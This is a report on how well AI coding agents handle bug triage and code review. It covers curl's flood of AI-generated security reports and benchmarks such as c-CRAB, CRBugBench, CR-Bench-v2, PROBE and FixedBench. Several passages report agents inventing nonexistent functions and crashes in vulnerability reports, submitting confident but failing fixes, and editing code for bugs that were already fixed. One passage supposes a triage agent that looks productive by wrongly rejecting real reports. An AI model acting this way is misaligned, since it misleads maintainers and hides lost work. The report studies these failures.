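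Automation could shorten these delays. Siavash and colleagues report that TianoForge cut average triage time from about 11 days to 7 minutes. Much of the 11 days was probably waiting, so the comparison doesn't show how many hours of work the system would save. The study also used only 75 reports, which is too few to test how reliably TianoForge would find rare urgent reports.

### curl's security reports

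The open-source project curl gives a more detailed and current picture. Its software transfers data over the internet and has billions of installations, so a security flaw could affect many people. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, lead developer Stenberg (2025) described how seven maintainers were handling three or four security reports a week in September 2025. They usually replied within an hour, then tested the claim and questioned the reporter, which could take days. They quickly dismissed most reports, and only a small fraction described real vulnerabilities.

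At first, AI mainly produced false reports. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), a set of slides from a talk, shows one that described a function that didn't exist and a crash that never happened. The project stopped paying rewards for vulnerabilities on 1 February 2026 and left HackerOne, the platform it had used to receive reports.

curl returned to HackerOne in March. According to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of one of Stenberg's posts, nearly every report now showed signs of AI assistance, but about 15 to 16 percent described confirmed vulnerabilities. The number of reports had also doubled. By May, curl was getting more than one a day, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes in *The pressure*. Stenberg's newsletter of 24 October 2026 describes several days that month with about ten reports each.

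Better reports made triage harder. The maintainers can quickly dismiss a report about a function that doesn't exist, but they may need hours or days to assess a detailed account of a real bug, because they have to work out whether an attacker could use it. They sometimes change their minds. In April 2026, Stenberg confirmed a vulnerability on a Friday afternoon and then decided it was "just a bug", according to his 18 April newsletter.

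In November, a scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. The maintainers confirmed 5 as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and decided that 3 were not bugs and 1 was completely wrong (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*).

Only 11 percent of the findings were vulnerabilities, but 91 percent identified a real fault. If a triage agent had closed the 40 findings that were not vulnerabilities, its security verdicts would all have been correct, but curl would have lost 36 bug reports. The completely wrong finding was the most dangerous to accept. Its proposed fix would have replaced correct code and, Stenberg writes, introduced the very vulnerability the finding described.

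The curl maintainers have changed their process to cope with the volume. Since 26 October, they have asked people to report low- or medium-severity vulnerabilities in the public issue tracker, where anyone can help assess them. They keep only the more serious ones private. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that over 90 percent of submissions in recent years were below high severity. The project also limits each contributor to two open pull requests, and under its disclosure policy, people are asked to explain problems briefly in their own words instead of pasting long AI-generated text.

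Under the new process, reporters partly decide how urgent a flaw is. A reporter who underestimates a serious flaw could publish it before a fix exists, although those who are unsure can still report privately.

The maintainers were still overloaded in late 2026, and Stenberg expected no relief for several months, but they were still finding the urgent reports. According to *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026), they brought forward the release of 14 October because of one particularly serious flaw, and fixed 21 lesser vulnerabilities in the same version. Ten days later, they had 13 more confirmed vulnerabilities waiting.

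### When a rejected ticket counts as a catch

A rejected ticket is a catch only if the triager was right to reject it. Suppose a team receives 100 bug reports, and 30 need no work. The triager rejects 25 of those, but also rejects 5 real bugs. The catch rate is 83 percent (25 of 30), and the team has lost 7 percent of the real bugs (5 of 70). The tracker shows only that the triager rejected 30 reports, and it would show the same number if 15 of the rejections had been wrong.

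This also distorts comparisons with an agent. If the company treats all 30 rejections as correct, an agent that makes no mistakes will appear to miss five catches, because it accepts the five real bugs that the triager wrongly rejected. Its apparent retention rate will be 83 percent, while an agent that repeats all the triager's mistakes will score 100 percent.

Trackers seldom contain the information needed to correct this, because people have little reason to return to a closed report. The reporter may give up or switch to another product. If a different user reports the same fault a year later and a developer fixes it, the developer will usually attach the fix to the new report and leave the old one closed as invalid. The labels are also unreliable. Joorabchi and colleagues found that developers often marked reports as non-reproducible when they meant that the problem was unimportant,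 irrelevant or already fixed.

Research has the same gap. Herzig and colleagues relabelled thousands of reports, but only ones that developers had accepted and resolved. Gön and colleagues tested whether language models could identify why a report was invalid. The best method scored 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect. All the reports in that test were invalid, so it doesn't measure how often a model would reject a real bug.

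The two kinds of mistake also have different consequences. Siavash and colleagues instruct their system to treat a report as valid and new when in doubt, which wastes some developer time but loses fewer real bugs. An agent with the opposite policy might clear the queue faster and look more productive, especially if reporters rarely complain.

A company can estimate how many of its rejections were right by having people re-read a sample of them. Herzig and colleagues needed about four minutes per report, and at that rate 200 reports would take about 13 hours. Rejected reports would probably take longer, since there is no fix to consult and someone may have to try to reproduce the fault. curl's rejections should be easier to check than most, because the maintainers explain each one and now discuss the less serious reports in public, where the reporter or another user can object.

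## Benchmarks that test agents against past review comments

Researchers can measure retention directly by giving an agent changes that people have already reviewed. They restore an old pull request to the state the human reviewer saw, hide the reviewer's comments and everything that happened afterwards, and let the agent review it. They then count how many of the reviewer's points the agent also raises.

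### How c-CRAB turns comments into tests

The hard part is deciding whether two differently worded comments make the same point. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, introduced a benchmark called c-CRAB that tests repaired code instead of comparing comments. They started with 1,313 human comments from 671 pull requests and prepared them in four steps:

1. GPT-5.2 discards questions, praise and other comments that don't identify a specific problem a test could check.
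2. The researchers rebuild the software environment in which the old code ran.
3. GPT-5.2 writes a test that fails on the code the reviewer saw and passes on the code after the author's fix.
4. A coding agent, Claude Code running the Sonnet 4.6 model, reads the human comment and tries to fix the code without seeing the test. If the test still fails, the researchers drop the comment.

This left 234 comments from 184 pull requests. To score a review tool, the researchers give its comments to the same coding agent, which revises the code. The tool gets credit for each human comment whose test then passes.

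One reviewer noticed that a function in python-telegram-bot, a library for writing chat bots, would crash if the rows of a keyboard layout weren't lists. The function is supposed to check whether a layout is valid, so the test gives it a layout with this problem and checks that it rejects the layout without crashing. OpenAI's Codex described the same problem in different words, and the repair based on its review passed the test. The two comments scored zero on a standard measure of word overlap.

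The researchers tested three commercial tools and the open-source PR-Agent:

| Tool | Comments per pull request | All tests passed | Tests that run the code | Tests that inspect the code's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 7.3 | 32.1% | 38.1% | 30.7% |
| Devin | 7.3 | 24.8% | 31.0% | 23.4% |
| PR-Agent | 2.8 | 23.1% | 38.1% | 19.8% |
| Codex | 1.8 | 20.1% | 38.1% | 16.1% |

Together, the four tools passed 97 of the 234 tests, or about 41 percent. The best individual score was 32 percent, which is more relevant to a company that plans to use only one tool.

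Only 42 of the tests run the code. The other 192 search its text for the expected change, so they can reject a different solution. In a pull request for the analytics product PostHog, the author limited column names to 200 characters, and the reviewer asked for a field type with no limit. Claude Code warned about the same limit but suggested 400 characters, which a similar field already used. The resulting repair failed because the test looked for the unlimited type. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues consider this the right result, since a higher limit doesn't solve the underlying problem. But the test seems too strict as a measure of retention, because Claude Code caught the defect and an author who read its warning might have chosen the better fix.

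Human reviewers score 100 percent in the paper only because step 4 removed every human comment that failed. The coding agent produced a passing repair for only 234 of the 481 human comments that had a working test, or about half. The remaining comments should be easier to act on, but a tool that makes the same point less explicitly could still lose credit because of a bad repair.

The opposite error is also possible, since the coding agent might fix a problem by itself while responding to an unrelated comment. The results include no run in which the agent revised the code without a review, so it isn't clear how many tests it would have passed anyway.

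The tools did best on comments about incorrect behaviour and unusual inputs, and worst on documentation and design. On maintainability, they passed between 8 and 27 percent of the tests. Some of the missed comments depended on a project's own conventions. For example, one reviewer asked an author to detect the Google Colab environment the way the rest of the project did, a convention a maintainer would know but a newcomer might not. c-CRAB may overstate how many comments of this kind tools recover, because step 1 removed any that a test couldn't check.

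### Reviews of agent instruction files

Retention was far lower in a study of agent instruction files, which are text files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md that tell coding agents how to behave in a repository. They might specify which commands to run or which folders to leave alone. A wrong instruction can affect many later tasks, and compilers and ordinary tests won't detect it.

Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, examined 2,870 pull requests that changed instruction files in 2,246 popular repositories. They report that 71.9 percent received no substantive review of the instruction file. In 949 cases, reviewers commented on other parts of the pull request but not on that file. The true share is probably higher than 71.9 percent, because the researchers included only pull requests with at least one comment from an account other than the author's.

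The researchers collected 1,987 concerns that human reviewers had raised. Two people checked each one against the repository, the discussion and the author's later changes, and they removed 25 as mistaken. Of the remaining 1,962, the researchers could test agents on 1,912, from 446 pull requests. Each agent had the full repository but no web access:

| Agent | Model | Concerns recovered |
|---|---|---|
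| OpenCode | DeepSeek-v4-pro | 75 (3.9%) |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62 (3.2%) |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 25 (1.3%) |

Together, they recovered 132 concerns, or 6.9 percent.

Two people judged the matches. To give an agent credit, a judge had to quote a passage from its review that raised the same concern in the same direction. Praise and neutral description didn't count, but the agent could use different words or propose a different fix. By this standard, Claude Code's warning about the PostHog limit would probably have counted. A second, stricter round of judging lowered the best score only from 3.9 to 3.5 percent, so strict matching doesn't seem to be the main reason for the low scores.

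The largest group of concerns was about missing content, such as a rule or command the agent would need. OpenCode recovered 27 of these 648, and the other two agents recovered fewer. No agent recovered any of the 38 concerns about things that had never existed in the project. A reviewer of the text-sharing program PrivateBin raised a concern of this kind about a file that referred to a nonexistent "public" directory. The three agents together recovered only one of the 146 complaints that an instruction was too trivial to be useful.

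Yang and colleagues conclude that agents miss concerns that require human judgement, such as whether a rule should exist, but their data only partly support this. OpenCode and Claude Code each recovered 5 of the 98 complaints that a rule was unwarranted, about the same share as for factual errors. But they recovered almost none of the 76 concerns about formatting and structure, which usually require much less judgement. No agent recovered more than about 7 percent of any kind of concern.

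This may be partly because the researchers ran each product's standard review command on the whole pull request. Most pull requests in the study also changed other files, and a tool built mainly to find bugs in code may produce few comments on a text file. Nearly a third of Codex's reviews were under 600 characters and didn't discuss the instructions. Agents might do much better if prompted to check every instruction against the project.

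Many of the missed concerns were substantive. Among concerns whose outcome the researchers knew, authors had acted on 71 percent of those that all three agents missed, compared with 55 percent of those that at least one agent recovered.

An agent tested on old pull requests can also look wrong because it knows about later events. In one case, a reviewer had confirmed that Java 21 was the current long-term-support version, but Codex and Claude Code both recommended Java 25. Java 25 became a long-term-support version in September 2025, so the agents were probably applying newer information to an older change, though Yang and colleagues call the recommendation a fabrication.

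### Whether human comments are a good answer key

Some researchers object to using human comments as the answer key. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* calls unfiltered comments "a poor proxy of review ground truth", because they include nitpicks and leave out valid points the reviewer missed. Its benchmark, CRBugBench, uses confirmed bugs instead, as does *CR-Bench-v2* (2026).

There is good evidence that raw comments are messy. *Code Review Automation* (2024) reports that about 25 percent of the examples inspected in GitHub datasets were noise. *DeepCRCEval* (2024) accepts only 3 percent of the comments in one dataset and 8 percent in another as ideal references. That standard may be too demanding for a test of retention. Between 38 and 46 percent of the comments were questions, which can also reveal a defect. About half the comments depended on code outside the fragment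 in the dataset, which wouldn't be a problem for an agent with the full repository.

Review comments can also be wrong. The PostHog reviewer warned that three 60-character column names would exceed the limit, but they total only 180 characters, which is within it.

Measuring whether an agent still catches the errors that people caught requires a record of those errors, and for code review that record consists largely of comments. A test on bugs that escaped review can show whether an agent improves on the reviewers, but not whether it would catch what they caught. Even CRBugBench takes half of its open-source cases from bugs that reviewers pointed out in comments.

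Trivial comments distort this measure by enlarging the denominator. If 40 of a reviewer's 100 comments are trivial and an agent recovers 30 of the other 60, its retention rate is 30 percent with the trivial comments included and 50 percent without them. Points the reviewer missed are a problem mainly when a benchmark counts every agent comment that doesn't match a reviewer's as a false alarm. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) avoids this by not reporting what share of agents' comments are correct. In c-CRAB, two researchers read 92 of the tools' comments and judged 77 useful, although the tools had recovered fewer than half of the human reviewers' points.

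More seriously, these benchmarks don't show how many of one reviewer's points a second person would raise. In *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar (2026) tested eight models on 100 pull requests and describes their results as far below human expert performance. Given only the code change and a short summary, the models raised 21 to 31 percent of the points human reviewers had made. Kumar suggests that a second person might find 50 to 70 percent, but the source cited for this, Bacchelli and Bird's study of Microsoft, didn't measure it. In the Lucent experiment, inspectors often found completely different defects. A second person might therefore also miss many of the first reviewer's points, so a low retention rate doesn't by itself show that an agent reviews worse than a person.

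### Two attempts to repair the answer key

*SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tries to improve the answer key by removing unreliable cases. It had a language model read each discussion three times and list the changes reviewers had prompted, and kept a pull request only if all three lists agreed. It then used SZZ to remove pull requests with bugs that developers had fixed later. Finally, people checked a sample of the remaining cases and removed those where reviewers had asked only for formatting or documentation changes. Functional changes rose from less than 15 percent of the key to about 32 percent.

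The finished benchmark has 500 pull requests with changes that an agent should request and 500 with no known problem. GPT-5 found the most changes, 36 percent overall and 65 percent of the functional ones, but only about 15 percent of its findings matched the answer key. Some of the others may have been valid, because SZZ can't find every problem that reviewers missed, but many were probably false alarms. The researchers read 100 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's unmatched findings about functional problems and attributed 48 to a failure to understand the surrounding code.

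Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered 38 percent of the changes in pull requests with one known change, but only 9 percent in those with five or more. It reported an average of about 1.3 problems per pull request, which limited how many changes it could recover. Results also varied between runs. Combining ten reviews by the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash raised its recovery rate from 14 to 30 percent. A single run may therefore be a poor guide to which errors an agent will reliably catch in place of human reviewers.

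*AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) supplements past review comments with problems that the reviewers missed. It started with 391 points from human reviews of 200 pull requests. Six language models then suggested more, and 80 software engineers checked the suggestions. This added 1,114 valid points, for a total of 1,505.

This key gives agents credit for valid findings that the reviewers overlooked, but it still excludes problems that neither the reviewers nor the six models noticed. The overall score is also a poor measure of how many of the reviewers' points an agent retains. Models supplied 74 percent of the key, so an agent could score 74 percent without raising any point from the human reviews. The paper's counts imply that the six models together raised only 31 of the reviewers' 391 points, or 8 percent. A team that adds agents' findings to its own answer key would need to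 score the reviewers' points separately to measure retention.

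## Benchmarks that test agents against confirmed bugs

Agents score much higher when they are tested against confirmed bugs instead of past review comments. On the benchmark CRBugBench, the best agent found 80 percent of the bugs that reviewers had caught and 64 percent of those they had missed. A project that replaced its reviewers with this agent might catch more bugs in total but would miss about a fifth of the bugs its reviewers would have caught.

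### How CRBugBench works

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* builds its 1,000 public tasks from 98 popular open-source projects. Half contain a bug that a reviewer pointed out and the author fixed before merging. The other half contain a bug that people found only after the merge.

To collect the caught bugs, the researchers started with 1.4 million review threads. They removed bot comments, very short comments and rejected comments, then sampled 8,639 of the remaining threads. A language model then discarded threads about style, naming, tests and other matters that weren't bugs, which left 865.

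For the missed bugs, they started with later pull requests that fixed a reported problem and used SZZ to trace each problem back to the pull request that introduced it. A language model then checked the matches.

The agent receives the project as it stood at the time, the proposed change, and the author's title and description. Nobody tells it that the change contains a bug. It writes a list of findings ranked by severity. Three language models from different companies then vote on whether any finding describes the known bug. The main score is recall at 5, which here is the share of tasks where the known bug is among the agent's top five findings.

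The researchers read 40 of the bugs and judged 37 to be real defects that a reviewer could have detected. At that rate, about one task in 13 is faulty, so even a perfect reviewer might not score 100 percent.

| Model | Bugs reviewers caught | Bugs reviewers missed | Average | Findings per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 58.3% | 2.8 |
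| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 57.3% | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 47.7% | 2.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 54.7% | 33.4% | 44.0% | 3.1 |

Each Opus 5 review cost about $3 and took about ten minutes. The model averaged 24 points higher than Opus 4.6, a model from five months earlier.

Much of this improvement seems to come from reporting more findings. If only the top finding counts, Opus 5 leads Opus 4.6 by only 6 points, 42 percent to 36 percent. The paper doesn't measure how many of the additional findings were false alarms, so it isn't clear how much more work Opus 5 would create for people reading its reviews.

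The researchers also built 800 tasks from two very large private codebases at one company. Scores on these tasks were up to 25.5 percentage points lower than on the public ones. In the private tasks, 23 percent of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46 percent in the public tasks, but this difference explained a fifth of the gap in scores. Other possible reasons are that agents lack knowledge of the company's business and that the models saw some of the public projects, including later fixes, during training.

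### What a project would gain and lose

CRBugBench has equal numbers of bugs that human reviewers caught and missed, so reviewers catch 50 of every 100 by construction. The best agent finds about 40 of the 50 they caught and about 32 of the 50 they missed. A project that replaced its reviewers with the agent would therefore catch about 72 bugs instead of 50, finding 32 that reviewers missed but missing 10 that they caught. A project that kept its reviewers and added the agent would catch about 82.

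Later tests might stop some of the 10 lost bugs, but the benchmark doesn't show how many.

The balance also depends on how good the reviewers are. While building the benchmark, the researchers found roughly equal numbers of caught and missed bugs, but they sampled and filtered the two groups differently. That makes it weak evidence that reviewers in these projects really catch half. If the agent's two rates stayed the same, other human catch rates would give these results for every 100 bugs:

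| People catch | Agent gains | Agent loses | Agent alone catches | Both together catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 45 | 6 | 69 | 75 |
| 50 | 32 | 10 | 72 | 82 |
| 80 | 13 | 16 | 77 | 93 |

If the reviewers caught more than about 76 percent of the bugs, the agent alone would catch fewer than they did. The true threshold may be lower, because very good reviewers probably leave mostly difficult bugs for the agent.

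Private code could reverse the result even for average reviewers. Suppose both of the agent's rates fell by 25.5 points, to 54 and 39 percent. If people caught 50 of 100 bugs, the agent would miss 23 of those and catch only 19 of the 50 that people missed. This case is pessimistic because 25.5 points was the largest fall among the four models tested on private code.

All of these figures cover only bugs that somebody eventually noticed. An agent may also find real bugs that nobody has reported, but the benchmark doesn't count them. On the other hand, SZZ can't trace bugs that developers fixed only by adding code, so the 64 percent may be too high if agents are worse at noticing missing code.

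### Which bugs agents miss

In a regression analysis, agents were less likely to find bugs in large changes, in changes that mixed several kinds of files, and in pull requests that were themselves bug fixes. The estimates imply that an agent that finds 70 percent of bugs in changes of average size would find about 58 percent in changes one standard deviation larger.

Non-local bugs, which require information from outside the changed lines, were also harder to find. An agent with a 50 percent chance of finding one would have about a 72 percent chance of finding a similar bug that was visible in the changed lines.

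Across six leading models, agents opened the file that contained the bug in 96 percent of runs and wrote a finding about that file in 80 percent, but identified the bug in only 56 percent. They mostly read and searched the code, and ran it in only about 8 percent of their steps. Running it sometimes helped. On a task from GitExtensions, a program for managing code changes, Opus 5 installed the development tools and built a small test, which proved that a required file was missing from the finished product. Other models did not find this bug.

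In a few cases, the description by the code's author misled the agents. On a task from Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request's description both stated what the code was supposed to do. On a task from the search engine Elasticsearch, Opus 5 treated the faulty line as an example of correct code and checked other parts of the file against it.

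The online shop's download feature could produce the same mistake. If the author writes that only administrators can download the full list, an agent might see that the code hides the button from everyone else and accept the false claim. A human reviewer could make this mistake too, but agents may make it more consistently. If every available model accepts the false description, running a second model won't catch the error.

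Compared with agents, people did relatively well on maintainability problems and badly on severe bugs and reliability problems. Part of this difference may come from how the researchers collected the missed bugs. Users tend to report crashes and lost data, but few people file a report because a function is hard to change. Severe bugs that reviewers miss are therefore more likely to become known than maintainability problems they miss, which makes reviewers look worse at catching severe bugs and better at catching maintainability problems.

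The benchmark leaves out most maintainability comments, and its 865 caught bugs came from only about 10 percent of the sampled threads. A retention rate of 80 percent on those bugs doesn't measure how many of the reviewers' other comments, such as complaints about duplicated code, an agent would also make.

### Useful comments that miss the known bug

Scores are much lower on *CR-Bench-v2*, from the software company Nutanix. Its main test has 174 tasks built from SWE-bench Verified. In each task, the agent reviews the pull request that introduced a known bug. The best systems found about 33 percent of the bugs.

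This doesn't necessarily conflict with CRBugBench. The original reviewers had missed all the bugs in *CR-Bench-v2*, so its results should be compared with those for the missed bugs in CRBugBench. *CR-Bench-v2* also tested older models. GPT-5 mini, which appears in both tests, found 33.7 percent of the bugs in *CR-Bench-v2* and 33.4 percent of the missed bugs in CRBugBench. The close match is partly luck, since the model could open other files in CRBugBench, while in *CR-Bench-v2* it saw only the change but could revise its review. Still, the match suggests that newer models account for much of the difference between 33 and 64 percent.

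The researchers also tested Gemini Code Assist, a commercial tool from Google. Language models judged 78 percent of its comments useful, but it found only 8.1 percent of the known bugs. A team could find most of its comments useful without realizing how many bugs it had missed.

The usefulness figure is also unreliable. Three language models judged the same comments, and their usefulness estimates for Gemini Code Assist were 58, 78 and 98 percent. Their estimates of the share of known bugs it found ranged only from 7.5 to 8.6 percent. People also find usefulness hard to judge. When three experienced developers sorted 60 comments into those that identified the bug, other valid suggestions and noise, pairs of them agreed on 48 to 75 percent of the comments.

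In one task, an agent using GPT-5.2 made a plausible comment but missed the bug. In the web framework Django, deleting a database index could crash if the same columns also had a rule requiring unique values. The agent instead warned that the change might not run on versions of Python older than 2.7. The developers classed this comment as noise, but a busy author might well have spent time checking it.

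### Agents tend to find the same bugs

If a company uses one agent to write code and another to review it, or has several agents review the same change, how many errors the review catches depends on how similar the agents' mistakes are. The best evidence comes from *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026), which took 20 open-source projects as they stood on 1 January 2025 and collected 2,457 bugs that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Agents had to find these bugs by searching the whole codebase rather than reviewing pull requests.

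When the researchers asked an agent to audit an entire project, it found less than 1 percent of the bugs. They then divided the files into 740 small batches and started a separate session for each. With this method, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result, finding 20.8 percent of the bugs at a cost of $1,185.

Fewer than 9 percent of any agent's findings in these sessions matched a bug that maintainers had fixed. But a panel of language models, which had to demonstrate each bug with a realistic input, confirmed 84 percent of a sample of the unmatched findings as real. A person who checked some of the panel's work agreed with 93 percent of the clear verdicts.

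A real bug may still not be worth a developer's time. Paina and colleagues estimate that maintainers, at their current pace, would leave more than two-thirds of the agents' valid findings unfixed for at least ten years. A team could receive mostly accurate reports and still have far too many to handle, as the curl maintainers did.

Agents and maintainers also noticed different kinds of bugs. Wrong calculations or comparisons made up 19 percent of the agents' findings and 10 percent of the maintainers' fixes. Missing code for a type of input the program was supposed to support made up 8 percent of the agents' findings and 18 percent of the fixes. In the online shop, an agent might notice that the code applies the wrong tax rate but overlook that it can't handle orders in a foreign currency. SZZ misses many bugs caused by missing code, so CRBugBench's 64 percent may be too high.

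The agents were much more alike in which bugs they found. The researchers ran GPT-5.6 Luna nine times and recorded which of the maintainers' bugs it found. Other models found 5 percent of the bugs that Luna never found and 87 percent of those it found every time. If models had found bugs at random within each bug type, they would have found 12 to 17 percent regardless of how often Luna found them.

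Some overlap is inevitable because some bugs are easier to see than others. Human teams that read the same requirements document also missed many of the same faults. But differences in how easy bugs are to see probably don't fully explain the results, because Luna's runs typically agreed with one another about six times as much as with the maintainers, even within the same type of bug.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* tested combinations of agents directly. GPT-5.6 Sol found 57 percent of the bugs alone and 61 percent when an orchestrating agent combined three of its reviews. When the three reviews came from different models, the result was 60 percent, so using different models made no clear difference. By the same calculation as before, Sol and human reviewers together would find about 75 percent. This comparison favours people, since the answer key includes every bug they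 caught and might omit bugs that only a second agent would find. Even so, adding two more models seems a poor substitute for a human reviewer.

Combining three reviews was also an expensive way to find more bugs, since it more than tripled the cost. Asking Sol for a more comprehensive review raised its score by about 5 points and slightly lowered the cost. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, which violate a program's implicit rules and rarely trigger automatic alarms. The simplest methods also worked best in that comparison.

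These results weaken the proposal in *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that coding agents supersede human inspection. The paper acknowledges that agents can silently approve defects unlike those in their training data, and recommends running several independent agents, perhaps based on different models, which must all agree before a change is accepted. It also warns that a model may fail to notice the kinds of security flaw it tends to introduce, and suggests adding specialised security reviewers. Several agents would catch more defects than one agent would, but they may be much less independent than the proposal assumes.

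A very small experiment in *Autonomous Code Review* (2026) suggests the same thing. Agents wrote fixes for 12 tickets, and models from a different company reviewed them. Of the 40 runs that finished, four passed the hidden tests, and all four had already passed before the review, so review didn't turn any failing fix into a passing one. However, the tickets may not have given the reviewers enough information to find every problem.

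### Results for newer models

Most published results for models newer than Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 come from companies that sell AI code review. In CodeRabbit's *GPT-6 Astra review* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra caught about 4 percent more known bugs than GPT-5.6 Sol and 22 percent more than Opus 5. According to Futurum Group's *GPT-6 Astra Sharpens Cross-File Bug Detection at a 2.5× Price*, the scores were 61.3 percent for Astra, 59.0 percent for Sol and 50.2 percent for Opus 5.

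Astra's advantage was larger on changes where the reviewer had to connect several files, at 20 percent over Sol and 33 percent over Opus 5. If independent tests confirm this, newer models may be getting better at finding the non-local bugs that agents have often missed. CodeRabbit calls its result early and directional.

The older models rank in the opposite order in CRBugBench, where Opus 5 was well ahead of Sol. CodeRabbit counts only bugs raised in actionable comments, and it evaluates those comments after they have passed through its own checks and filters, according to its Opus 5 report. Opus 5's lead in CRBugBench depended heavily on listing more findings, so filtering might remove much of it. A company can't safely choose a model from a public ranking if its own review tool handles the model's findings differently than the benchmark does.

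Newer or more expensive models don't always catch more bugs. In another test with 105 known issues, CodeRabbit found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 caught 65 in comments a developer could act on, while the cheaper Opus 4.8 caught 66. CodeRabbit reports that more reasoning made the later Fable 5.1's reviews slower but not better overall.

How a company uses its models can also matter. DoorDash, a food delivery company, built a test from 105 cases and gave more weight to severe problems. Its own review system, in which one model gathers information before another writes the review, found 54 percent of the problems by weight, while a single pass by GPT-5.5 found 31 percent. Because the two systems used different models, the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from gathering information first.

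### Why scores range from under 4 to about 80 percent

The highest scores on different review benchmarks are so far apart partly because the benchmarks test very different tasks:

| Benchmark | Highest recall | Model or tool | Answer key | What the agent reviewed | How a finding gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 3.9% | DeepSeek-v4-pro | Reviewers' concerns about instruction files | A pull request and its repository | Two people look for the same concern |
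| Paina and colleagues | 20.8% | GPT-5.6 Sol | Bugs that maintainers later fixed | A whole repository | A model decides whether one fix would resolve both problems |
| Kumar | 31% | A model from early 2026 or before | Review comments | A change and a short summary | A model compares the comments |
| c-CRAB | 32.1% | Claude Code | Review comments that a test can check | A pull request | Code repaired from the review passes a test |
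| *CR-Bench-v2* | 33.7% | GPT-5 mini | Bugs reviewers missed | A change and its description | Average of three models' judgements |
| CRBugBench | 64.2% | Claude Opus 5 | Bugs reviewers missed | A pull request and its repository | Majority vote of three models on the top five findings |
| CRBugBench | 79.6% | Claude Opus 5 | Bugs reviewers caught | A pull request and its repository | Majority vote of three models on the top five findings |

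Some models appear in more than one study, which helps separate these causes. The answer key seems to have the largest effect. GPT-5.5 found 63 percent of the bugs reviewers caught in CRBugBench, but only 1.3 percent of the concerns reviewers raised about instruction files. It had access to the full repository in both tests. The review software differed, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

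Invented bugs can inflate scores. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) reported an F1 score of 0.847 on synthetic examples and 0.066 on real pull requests. F1 combines recall with precision (the share of findings that are correct). A company that tested an agent by planting obvious faults in its code could easily conclude, wrongly, that the agent was ready to replace its reviewers.

The amount of code an agent has to search also affects the share of bugs it finds. At the same reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Luna found 48 percent of missed bugs when it reviewed the pull request that introduced them, but 17 percent of maintainers' bugs when it searched whole repositories. The pull request result is more relevant to a company replacing code review.

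Model age accounts for the 24-point gap between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 on CRBugBench, although the number of findings also contributes. Opus 5 scores 42 percent when only its top finding counts and 77 percent when its top ten do. Tools that try to avoid false alarms may therefore look weak on recall. Foma (2026), a blog written by an AI agent, reports that the leading tool on GitHub's ReviewBench found 26 percent of confirmed problems with 88 percent precision. Another tool, Greptile, had 51 percent recall and 76 percent precision on a benchmark from the company Martian, according to a post on Greptile's own website, *Greptile Ranks #1 on Martian's AI Code Review Benchmark* (Butler, 2026).

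The matching rule probably matters less than the other factors. In *CR-Bench-v2*, the three judges gave the same GPT-5 mini reviews scores of 28, 36 and 37 percent. A 9-point difference could easily reverse the ranking of two similar agents, but it is small compared with the range across benchmarks. Tests of repaired code, as in c-CRAB, may have a larger effect, since they can reject correct warnings.

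## Tests of whether agents question tickets and requirements

Coding agents given a ticket for a bug that has already been fixed still edit the code in at least a third of cases. They also rarely ask about missing requirements unless instructed to. Most coding benchmarks don't test whether agents doubt a ticket or ask what it means, though both are central to triage and grooming.

### Why bug-fixing benchmarks miss these errors

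Every task in SWE-bench comes from a ticket that led to a merged fix, and at least one test must fail before the fix and pass after it. The tickets are therefore all valid, new and unresolved, so the benchmark never penalizes an agent for always editing the code, and gives it zero on any task where it replies that the software works as intended. If a customer complained that an online shop's order spreadsheet left out cancelled orders, an agent with a perfect SWE-bench score might well add them without checking whether the team had left them out on purpose.

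In daily use, companies may rely on an even weaker signal, whether the agent submitted a fix at all. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four models five times each on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 submitted a fix in every run, but only 44 percent of its runs passed the tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a fix in 70 percent of its runs, and 50 percent of all its runs passed. A company that counted submissions would choose GPT-5, although Gemini fixed more bugs.

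Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that training has the same bias, since most training tasks require a change. They did not test this explanation.

### Tickets for bugs that are already fixed

The FixedBench benchmark measures abstention, an agent's decision to change nothing because no change is needed. It consists of 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks with the correct fix already applied. The agent receives the original ticket and may add tests or documentation, but any change to the program's code counts as a failure. Five models made such changes in 35 to 65 percent of cases.

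The wording of the instructions made a large difference. The researchers tried four versions on two of the models and recorded how often each correctly left the code alone:

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The ticket alone | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the ticket | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the problem, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the problem, then fix it or report that it is gone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

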